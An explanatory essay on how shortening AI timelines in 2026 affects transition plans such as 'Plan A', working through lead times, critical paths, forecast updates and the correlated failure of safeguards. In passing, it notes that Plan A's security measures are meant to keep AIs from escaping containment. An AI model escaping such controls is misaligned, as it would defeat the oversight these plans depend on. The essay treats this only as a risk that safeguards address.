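# What sudden shortening of AI timelines does to plans for the transition to advanced AI

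## What a transition plan is and what it means for timelines to shorten

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A transition plan describes how to get safely from today's AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Such plans depend on protective measures that take years to put in place, such as technical research, secure buildings, laws and treaties, so planners have to guess how many years they have. During 2026, some prominent forecasters sharply reduced their estimates. How much a shorter timeline damages a plan depends on how long the plan's parts take and on what has changed when someone reports that timelines have shortened.

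### Transformative AI and timelines

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy adopted the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something milder, so the organisation later published a note charting six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the effect of the Black Death or either world war. In the note's usage, a forecast gives the date by which the impact has become more or less unavoidable, even if it has not happened yet. The effects of industrialisation may have reached that point by 1810, when most of them still lay ahead. A safeguard that is ready only when the effects become visible may therefore be too late.

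The definition is hard to use in forecasting. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared several versions and found it far from obvious what a change comparable to the Industrial Revolution would amount to in practice. Forecasters mostly predict when narrower milestones will be reached instead. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs, which it calls the Automated Coder. Others use the full automation of AI research, or an AI that matches the top one per cent of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks. These milestones could be reached years apart, so two forecasters who give different dates do not necessarily disagree.

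A timeline, in this literature, is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. People often quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out how uncertain the forecaster is. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder arrives by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it arrives by January 2035. (The group's model had produced 70% and nearly 90% from his inputs, which he thought too confident.) His median falls before 2030, but he still gives a 20% chance that the milestone comes after January 2035 or never. The group's forecasts are also conditional on AI companies going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government holding them back. If a treaty slowed AI down, a later arrival would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

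### What a transition plan contains

The most detailed plan so far is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually known by its subtitle, Plan A. It presents its recommendations as a story in which the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, lays out the sequence in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of AI chips, trace existing chips, and move them into data centres that each side can inspect. From the early 2030s they let AI capabilities rise under a shared ceiling. In the mid-2030s they halt at roughly the level of the best human minds and put those AIs to work, under guard, on making superintelligence safe. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development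 over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

Safeguards are the protective parts of such a plan, and five are common. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems pursue what people intend, even in work that people can no longer check. Security stops rival states and criminals from stealing a trained model, and in Plan A it also keeps the AIs from escaping. Public support lets an elected government impose burdensome restrictions and keep them in force. Laws and institutions give somebody the authority and staff to inspect AI companies and, if necessary, stop them. An international agreement removes each country's main reason for hurrying, the fear that another country will build advanced AI first.

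Plan A works out the agreement and the security in great detail, but gives much less detail on how Americans come to want any of this. Alexander acknowledges that the story grants the United States unusual foresight and determination from the start, while other countries must behave plausibly. Plan A therefore more or less assumes one of the five safeguards and allots no time for building it.

### Lead time, slack and the critical path

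Lead time is the time from the decision to build a safeguard until the safeguard works. The last word matters: a law with no inspectors to enforce it does not yet work. Slack is the time left over if the safeguard is finished before people need it, and it is negative if the safeguard is late:

slack = date of need − (starting date + lead time)

A safeguard that takes six years will be ready in 2032 if work on it begins in 2026. That is three years early if transformative AI arrives in 2035, but four years late if it arrives in 2028.

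Because the arrival date is a probability distribution, slack is too. Halstead's figures imply a 40% chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2030 and a 20% chance that it arrives after January 2035. A planner who needs the six-year safeguard before the Automated Coder arrives therefore has between a 20% and 40% chance of having it in time. Cutting the lead time from six years to four would raise that chance to about 40%, but the safeguard would still be more likely than not to arrive late.

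Where those two years could come from depends on the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another. GAO's *Ten Best Practices*, scheduling guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, explains that this chain sets a programme's earliest completion date, and that activities along it generally have the least slack. Suppose the six years consist of two to pass a law, one to set up an agency, and three to hire and train its inspectors, while engineers spend two of those years developing the inspectors' instruments. Finishing the instruments in one year would not shorten the plan, because there would still be nobody to use them. Similarly, Plan A estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to have ready. But the monitors are of little use until two governments have struck a deal, found the chips and moved them.

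A transition plan differs from an ordinary project, such as building a bridge, because AI developers do not wait when a safeguard is delayed. An agreement to slow AI would give every other safeguard more time. On Plan A's dates, the six-year safeguard would be two years late if superintelligence arrived in 2030 and eight years early if it arrived in 2040. Such a plan depends heavily on getting the agreement first.

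### Three ways for a timeline to shorten

People say that timelines have shortened when a forecast has moved earlier, when AI progress has sped up, or when they expect a faster takeoff. Takeoff is the period of rapid progress from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. News reports tend to treat these three changes as the same, but they call for different responses.

A forecast can change because forecasters revise their methods or assumptions, even if nothing in the world has changed. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from how the group measured progress. It had reanalysed old data points and adopted a new version of a benchmark that tracks how long a task AI can complete, produced by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates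 AI models. Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought AI must manage to reach the milestone, from three years to about one. The rest of the change reflected actual AI progress, as coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the preceding months.

The measurement part of the update corrected the forecast without changing when the Automated Coder would arrive. If it was always going to arrive in mid-2028, a plan made for late 2029 was already a year and a half too late, and the April 2026 update revealed this. Because there is no new speed-up to reverse, the sensible response is to plan again by asking which safeguards can still be finished in time, which have a shorter version, and why the old estimate was wrong.

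Faster progress does leave less time. The best evidence that progress has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of what the assessors found most informative. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic's current rate of progress is about twice its earlier rate, and that METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

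If the pace of AI progress doubles in 2026 in the small example, the nine years of progress left before transformative AI take four and a half years, and the arrival date moves from 2035 to the middle of 2030. The six-year safeguard is then finished about a year and a half late instead of three years early, unless the same AI systems also speed up the work on it. Planners still have to replan, but now they can also act on the cause, since returning progress to its old pace would restore the lost four and a half years. Lifland and colleagues therefore call for a pause or a deliberate slowing of frontier development, followed by an international agreement.

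An acceleration that forecasters already expected does not shorten their timelines. The AI Futures Project's model already assumed that AI would speed up AI research. The group changed its forecast in November because progress was faster than it had expected. It interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, and less than three months earlier even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at under 4%. All of the group's forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The November update therefore combined a revised forecast with a report of faster progress, and planners have to distinguish the two.

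Takeoff can be faster than expected even if human-level AI arrives no sooner. Suppose human-level AI still comes in 2035, but superintelligence follows in two months instead of the two years planners had allowed. If the six-year safeguard has to be ready when human-level AI arrives, it still has three years of slack. But planners lose most of the time they had set aside for work between human-level AI and superintelligence, such as passing emergency legislation or having human-level AIs do safety research. Most of Plan A's alignment research is scheduled for this period. The remedy is to move that work to before human-level AI arrives, or to slow the takeoff.

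*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, makes separate assumptions about when powerful AI will arrive and about acceleration once AI automates research. Such acceleration would leave very little calendar time to notice a problem and react, so the paper considers handing more of the safety work to AI in that case. It also assumes that capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power and research effort that go into them. This can hold at any calendar speed, so developers could still test each new system before building the next in a fast takeoff, provided the testers can keep up.

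Forecasts of arrival and takeoff can move in opposite directions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's arrival dates moved slightly closer, but its forecast takeoff became somewhat slower because its model now accounted for the training runs that AI companies need before software improvements take effect. Still, early arrival and fast takeoff probably go together more often than not. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, gives two reasons. First, software improvements feed back on themselves faster than improvements in chip design or production, and AI will probably automate the faster loops first, so an early takeoff is likely to be driven by software. Second, if each step in capability is hard and expensive, arrival will be late and takeoff slow. A planner who learns that AI is coming early should therefore also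 expect less time after it arrives.

### How a date gets into a plan that never mentions one

Shah and colleagues explicitly say it is plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that developers could put into practice quickly if they had to, and they concentrate on measures that fit the way companies already train models. They acknowledge that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time.

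Most plans don't state the earliest arrival date of AI for which they would work, but one can calculate it by adding each indispensable safeguard's lead time to its start date and taking the latest result. If the last safeguard will be ready in 2035, the plan works only if AI arrives in 2035 or later, whatever its authors believe about AI. Several safeguards may depend on the same unstated date, so an earlier arrival could make them all fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure.

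Budgets depend on a date of this kind. A foundation that spends a small share of its endowment each year expects its spending in later years to be useful. That expectation would be wrong if AI research were fully automated by the end of 2027. In that case, according to Forethought, people working on AI safety would be fairly rich but would probably be unable to spend most of the money effectively before then.

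Training takes longer still. A seventeen-year-old recruited by an outreach programme in 2026 might finish a first degree around 2031 and a doctorate around 2036. Forethought therefore rates outreach to school and college students as much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. Support for candidates in state or junior national offices has the same problem, because the benefit comes when they reach higher office. Even if the people running these programmes have no view on AI timelines, they are relying on there being enough time for students to finish their degrees or politicians to advance. Building a secure data centre involves a similar commitment, because the owner has to settle the site, power supply and much of the protection before construction starts, and changing them later means redoing some of the work.

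Legal deadlines are the most explicit, and they often have nothing to do with AI. In *NIST IR 8547* (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed phasing out the forms of encryption that a quantum computer could break, discouraging the weaker ones after 2030 and forbidding all of them after 2035. In June 2026 an executive order in effect made 2030 a compliance deadline for the most important federal systems, and the White House budget office set 2035 for the rest. These dates are based in good part on how long migration takes. *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Entrust, 2026) cites NIST guidance that moving from a new cryptographic standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years. NIST finished the first replacement standards in August 2024, so full use would come between 2034 and 2044 at that pace, and 2035 is near the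 early end of that range. Agencies now budget, hire and buy equipment to meet the 2035 deadline. Any plan for securing AI that relies on those federal systems is also tied to that date, even if AI forecasts change.

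## How forecasts of transformative AI moved from 2023 to 2026

Forecasts of advanced AI have moved in both directions since 2023. AI researchers as a group brought their dates forward by more than a decade between two surveys a year apart. The AI Futures Project pushed its dates back during 2025, then brought them forward three times in 2026. Some of these moves were due to faster progress, and others to new models, corrected errors and changed milestones.

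### The researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts, a research group, asks people who publish at leading AI venues when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. It defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2060. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers answered, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2047. The equivalent date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

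The most likely cause of the shift is that ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and showed researchers more progress than they had expected. AI Impacts also recruited from six venues in 2023 instead of two, which may account for a little of the shift. The definitions stayed the same, so they cannot explain it.

The direction of the change is more reliable than the dates. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet forecasts for these two milestones were 69 years apart in the same survey. Respondents' answers evidently depended on the wording of the questions as well as on their expectations about the technology.

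### AI 2027 and the longer dates of 2025

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a future in which AI automates coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. The year 2027 was the authors' mode, the single year they thought most likely, but many readers took it for their median. Their medians were later because the distribution has a long tail. AI this advanced might take decades to arrive, but it cannot arrive before today.

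The AI Futures Project published its past median forecasts in January 2026 in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians below are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the group defines as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group reported in April 2026.

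| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's AGI median | Eli Lifland's AGI median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. Several newspapers made Kokotajlo's change look larger by comparing the old mode with a date from the group's new model. Some attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the website used Lifland's inputs at the time.

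Much of the delay in Lifland's forecast came from modelling. He moved his forecast to 2033 after the group corrected errors in its earlier model and evidence emerged that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved it to 2035 when he saw intermediate results from the AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025.

Events played a larger part in Kokotajlo's move to later dates. In August 2025 he said he broadly agreed with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt about timelines. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt had thought AI might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by then, and it did not. But the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared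 with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. Forecasters moved their dates back while measured progress was speeding up because they had allowed for an even larger acceleration.

The new model also replaced the "superhuman coder" milestone from *AI 2027* with the Automated Coder, which is somewhat easier to achieve. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 in April 2025, and his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032 when the new model came out. His forecast for the same milestone had therefore moved later by more than the gap between those dates.

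*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate of the pace to 70–90%.

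That estimate depends on the averaging method. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would already have given 75%. In August the group also dropped some expired predictions and changed how it graded AI's contribution to research, so faster progress does not fully explain the higher figure. Some of the scenario's events had not happened. China had not merged its AI projects, and the survey the group used showed no rise in public attention to AI.

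### The return to shorter dates in April 2026

The AI Futures Project reversed direction in April 2026 and shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030.

METR's time horizon was the main evidence. METR originally estimated that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For recent models, according to *METR Time Horizons*, the doubling time is about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The AI Futures Project had assumed a doubling time of five and a half months, which Kokotajlo cut to four and Lifland to four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks at 80% reliability.

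A rough calculation shows how much each change matters. AI reached three-hour tasks at 80% reliability in April 2026. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a three-year task is 2,000 times longer, which is 11 doublings. At five and a half months each, these take 60 months. A one-year task is only about 9.4 doublings away, and at four months each they take 38 months. Of the 22 or 23 months saved, about 16 come from the faster doubling and 6 from the lower requirement. (The group's own dates are earlier than this calculation gives, because its model allows each doubling to take less time than the one before.)

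Kokotajlo lowered the requirement based on his own judgement, after being impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The faster doubling came partly from measurement and partly from new models staying on the fast trend that began in 2024.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. This revenue shows that AI's improvement was not confined to benchmarks, though it is a poor measure of how close AI is to working without programmers.

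### The August 2026 method

A serious weakness of time horizons as a forecasting tool is that nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of the method subtracts one and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's inputs it works as follows:

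1. Uplift is 2x in August 2026, so the remainder is 1.
2. A company could do without its human engineers at 20x, when the remainder is 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings.
4. Each doubling takes five months, so the whole climb takes about 21 months.

If the count starts in mid-August 2026, the Automated Coder arrives in late May 2028. Uplift passes 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. Most of the visible change comes in the last few months, so anyone who waits for a large speed-up before acting has little time to react.

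The doubling time is the least reliable input. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The uplift above 1x therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. This doubling time was lengthened to about three and a half months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The two surveys are also hard to compare. The first figure is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the difference in method.

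The starting uplift of 2x is also uncertain. A METR study measured only 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2x would move the arrival date to May 2029, while keeping 2x but using a doubling time of 3.6 months would move it to November 2027.

A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that however much AI multiplies a programmer's output (its "uplift"), a company with no programmers would have no output to multiply. A forecast of full automation therefore needs evidence that AI can work alone. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the work, which makes uplift a reasonable proxy for how much is left to automate. That seems right as long as the transition stays gradual. The exact uplift threshold matters little, since raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's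 median, adds less than four months to the forecast. The objection would matter far more if uplift stopped growing while some essential part of the job still needed a person.

The full model lets the doubling time shrink as AI takes over more tasks, and it combines uplift with time horizons and AI companies' revenue. After adjusting its output by judgement, the forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

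| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because he chose the inputs to all three, and the group acknowledges that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views. The dates had moved by about half a year since April, but most of that shift coincided with a change of method, so it is not good evidence that AI progress had sped up over the summer.

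In August, the group began requiring its forecasts to assume that only technical limits slow progress. Earlier forecasts were inconsistent on this point. The group's supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some forecasters explicitly assumed no such delays. A forecaster who had been allowing for regulation would report an earlier date under the new rule, even without learning anything new about AI. Nobody can say how much of the change between April and August came from the new rule.

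### METR's assessment and the November update

Better evidence of faster progress came in November, from METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

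The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. It is fairly certain that progress sped up, but not by how much. The tasks were also well specified and may not represent messier work.

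*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the current acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Some of the acceleration probably predates the August forecasts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

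The AI Futures Project responded within days. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. By 10 November, he and all his colleagues expected it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

Their methods gave different dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Continuing the recent pace of progress, with no further acceleration, gave the end of 2027 or somewhat earlier. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff reported gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from running the existing model and keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's findings. That result deserves the least weight because, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than 4% of simulations had reached such a speed-up by November. The method therefore relies on a small and unusual set of futures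 from a model that had just been badly wrong, for reasons the group could not firmly establish.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters moved too far. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not experimental compute, the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas. If that had grown to twice its trend level, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. (In that case AI would still be an indirect cause.)

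Tadepalli also distrusts staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls at Anthropic, these reached 12x. He calculates that even a 7x speed-up would mean Anthropic would sooner lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up only 40% of headcount to keep using frontier AI, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. But the alternative in that question was GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than no AI at all, so 1.3x probably understates AI's total effect.

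These arguments cast more doubt on what caused the acceleration than on whether it happened. Tadepalli's other point is harder to answer. METR studied the automation of AI research, and its findings do not show how quickly an AI that excels at research would come to excel at everything else. If that step requires data from other fields, and the data takes years to collect, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive in 2027 and Top-Expert-Dominating AI much later.

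Other forecasts moved less than the AI Futures Project's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though, not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He also thinks many people were catching up on evidence they should have considered months earlier. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

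### How past forecasts fared, and who still expects later dates

In October 2026, Todd (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

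Forecasts were furthest off on open problems in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Todd attributes his errors largely to uncertainty about whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the new one continued. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it tested, and linked the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. But it found that forecasters had overestimated progress in an earlier exercise covering 2025.

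Todd's scoring mostly tests predictions about benchmarks and revenue over a year or two. It cannot yet test predictions about when AI will do most jobs. People who expected little effect on employment or economic output by now were right. Some people expect transformative AI to arrive late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and they can accept all these results without changing their forecasts.

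That may partly explain why a panel polled by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 still gave distant dates. The milestone was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens within the century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Without that assumption, the medians could only be the same or later.

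These dates are much later than forecasts for the Automated Coder because the milestone is broader. Breadth does not explain the gap with the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a milestone about as broad, are roughly two decades earlier. The panel answered before METR's assessment came out, but much of the disagreement is about how quickly automated AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else, which METR did not study.

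## Why separate safeguards can miss the same deadline together

A planner who takes both the AI Futures Project and the expert panel seriously has to allow for transformative AI arriving in either 2028 or 2050. Having five safeguards does not spread that risk, because all five need time and an earlier arrival date leaves less time for all of them at once. They seem independent because different people build them by different methods, and a setback in alignment research does not slow down a security engineer.

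### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting the safeguards to fail together has four premises:

1. Each safeguard has a long lead time.
2. Planners schedule all the safeguards against the same arrival date.
3. A half-built safeguard gives much less than half the protection of a finished one.
4. Nobody can cut lead times as fast as the deadline moves.

If safeguards all have long, fixed lead times and are scheduled for the same date, they will all be late if that date arrives early enough. This is a disaster only if unfinished safeguards are nearly useless. Otherwise, the plan would lose protection gradually.

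The claim that safeguards have long lead times would be wrong if most of them could be working within months of a decision. A law that passes in a week is not a counterexample if the agency enforcing it then needs years to hire inspectors. The evidence varies a good deal between safeguards.

Planners can rely on the same arrival date for advanced AI without agreeing on it or even stating it. To refute the claim that they do, someone would have to show that the safeguards are due at widely separated times, or that enough of them would be finished even if advanced AI arrived on the earliest plausible date.

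The premise about half-built safeguards doesn't hold when the first half of the work brings most of the benefit. This is quite likely for some safeguards, because sensible engineers fix the worst weaknesses first.

The premise about cutting lead times is stronger than the argument needs. A six-year safeguard begun in 2026 would be finished in 2032, three years before a 2035 arrival. If the arrival date moves to 2028, its builders have to cut four years from the work, so the argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody can cut a six-year job to two. Money, emergency powers and AI labour might make such a cut possible, although Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people cannot always leave the preparation to future AI systems.

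### Common-cause failure

The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. For example, a flood could ruin both a power station's main pump and its backup. An aircraft once crashed because the same vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety.

Backups make common causes relatively more important, because they remove most of the other ways to fail. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed the common-cause failures that reactor operators reported between 1980 and 1995, and it warns that these can be a major cause of failure in highly redundant systems. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws safety lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, makes the same point by separating the chance that a common cause defeats two barriers from the chance that each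 fails by itself. If each barrier fails independently one time in 100, both will fail by coincidence about one time in 10,000. A common cause that defeats both one time in 1,000 would therefore produce about ten times as many joint failures.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this reasoning to methods of aligning AI. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where any one of them working is enough for safety. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, in which case ten techniques are no safer than one.

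Dung and Mai also judged that extreme or sudden growth in AI capabilities could make four of seven real alignment techniques fail, and perhaps a fifth. Some of these use one AI to train a more capable one, and after a large jump in capabilities the older system might be too weak to judge the newer. These judgements are theoretical rather than experimental. If they are right, fast progress can make alignment techniques already in use fail, as well as leaving too little time to finish other safeguards.

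The early arrival of advanced AI ends the time available for building safeguards, rather than breaking them as a flood might. It can therefore affect safeguards that share no staff, money or technology.

### The chance that every safeguard is late

Let T be the date when AI arrives, and let qᵢ(t) be the chance that safeguard i is late if AI arrives at date t. If the safeguards' delays are otherwise unrelated, the chance that all n of them are late is:

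P(all late) = Σₜ P(T = t) × q₁(t) × q₂(t) × … × qₙ(t)

For each possible arrival date, we multiply the safeguards' chances of being late on that date, then average the results, weighting each date by its probability in the forecast.

Someone who treats the safeguards as independent does this in the opposite order, averaging each one's chance of being late over all the dates and then multiplying the averages. This usually underestimates the chance that all of them will be late. An early date makes all the safeguards likely to be late and a later one makes them all likely to be ready, but averaging first hides this connection. The two methods agree if the date is certain or doesn't affect whether the safeguards are ready.

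For two safeguards with the same chances, the size of the error is easy to state:

P(both late) = (average of q)² + variance of q

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this relationship for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers had hoped to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each answer by a vote among the versions. Eckhardt and Lee showed that even if the teams work independently, their programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult. Some inputs are hard for every team, so the programs tend to fail on the same ones. In a transition plan, the early arrival of advanced AI corresponds to a hard input, so keeping the teams apart does not prevent their safeguards from missing the deadline together.

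The result extends to any number of safeguards with different lead times. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) implies that if a later date never makes a safeguard less likely to be ready, the chance that all are late is at least the product of their separate chances of being late. The same holds for the chance that all are ready.

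That condition is plausible for most safeguards, but not certain for all. Forethought notes that if AI research is not fully automated until 2045, the AI safety community will have had 20 more years to learn and accumulate resources. But it might also have fewer good ways to spend the money, because the field may be crowded or the important work may have moved to China.

A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AI arrives in either 2028 or 2035, with equal probability. Each of five safeguards has a 20% chance of being ready in 2028 and a 90% chance in 2035, so each is ready 55% of the time and late 45% of the time. Treating them as independent gives:

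0.45⁵ ≈ 1.8%

Working date by date gives:

½ × 0.8⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 16.4%

The true chance that all five safeguards are late is about nine times what it would be if their delays were independent, and almost all of it comes from the 2028 scenario. When one safeguard is late, each of the others is late 72% of the time, compared with 45% overall.

These probabilities are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much readiness differs between the two dates. If each safeguard had a 50% chance of being ready on the earlier date and 60% on the later one, the average would still be 55%, but all five would be late only 2.1% of the time. Whether AI came in 2028 or 2035 would hardly affect safeguards that take a few months or several decades. The common cause matters most for safeguards that would be finished between those two years.

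If new evidence raises the chance of arrival in 2028 from 50% to 80%, each safeguard's chance of being ready falls from 55% to 34%, and the chance that all five are late rises from 16% to 26%. If planners became certain of 2028, the chance that all five are late would reach 33%. The safeguards would then be independent again, because the date would no longer vary, and each would be unlikely to be ready. Even then, the most likely outcome is that exactly one of the five is finished. Most of the safeguards would therefore probably miss an early deadline, but not necessarily all of them.

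### Plans that need one safeguard and plans that need all five

The shared date also makes it more likely that all five safeguards are ready. The chance is 5% if they are treated as independent and about 30% with the shared date, because nearly all of them tend to be ready when that date is 2035. Whether the shared date hurts a plan therefore depends on how many safeguards the plan needs.

| Safeguards the plan needs | Chance of having enough, if independent | Chance of having enough, with the shared date |
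|---|---|---|
| At least one | 98% | 84% |
| At least two | 87% | 63% |
| At least three | 59% | 52% |
| At least four | 26% | 46% |
| All five | 5% | 30% |

The shared date hurts a plan that needs only one safeguard to work and helps a plan that needs all of them. Huseby and Dahl give the general rule in *STK3405*, a lecture course at the University of Oslo. Wrongly assuming that parts fail independently makes a system look more reliable than it is if it needs only one working part, and less reliable if it needs them all. For systems in between, the error can go either way.

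The table holds each safeguard's average chance at 55% and changes only whether the safeguards succeed and fail together, so "helps" does not mean that early arrival helps anyone. If AI arrives in 2028, a plan that needs all five safeguards has about one chance in 3,000 of being complete.

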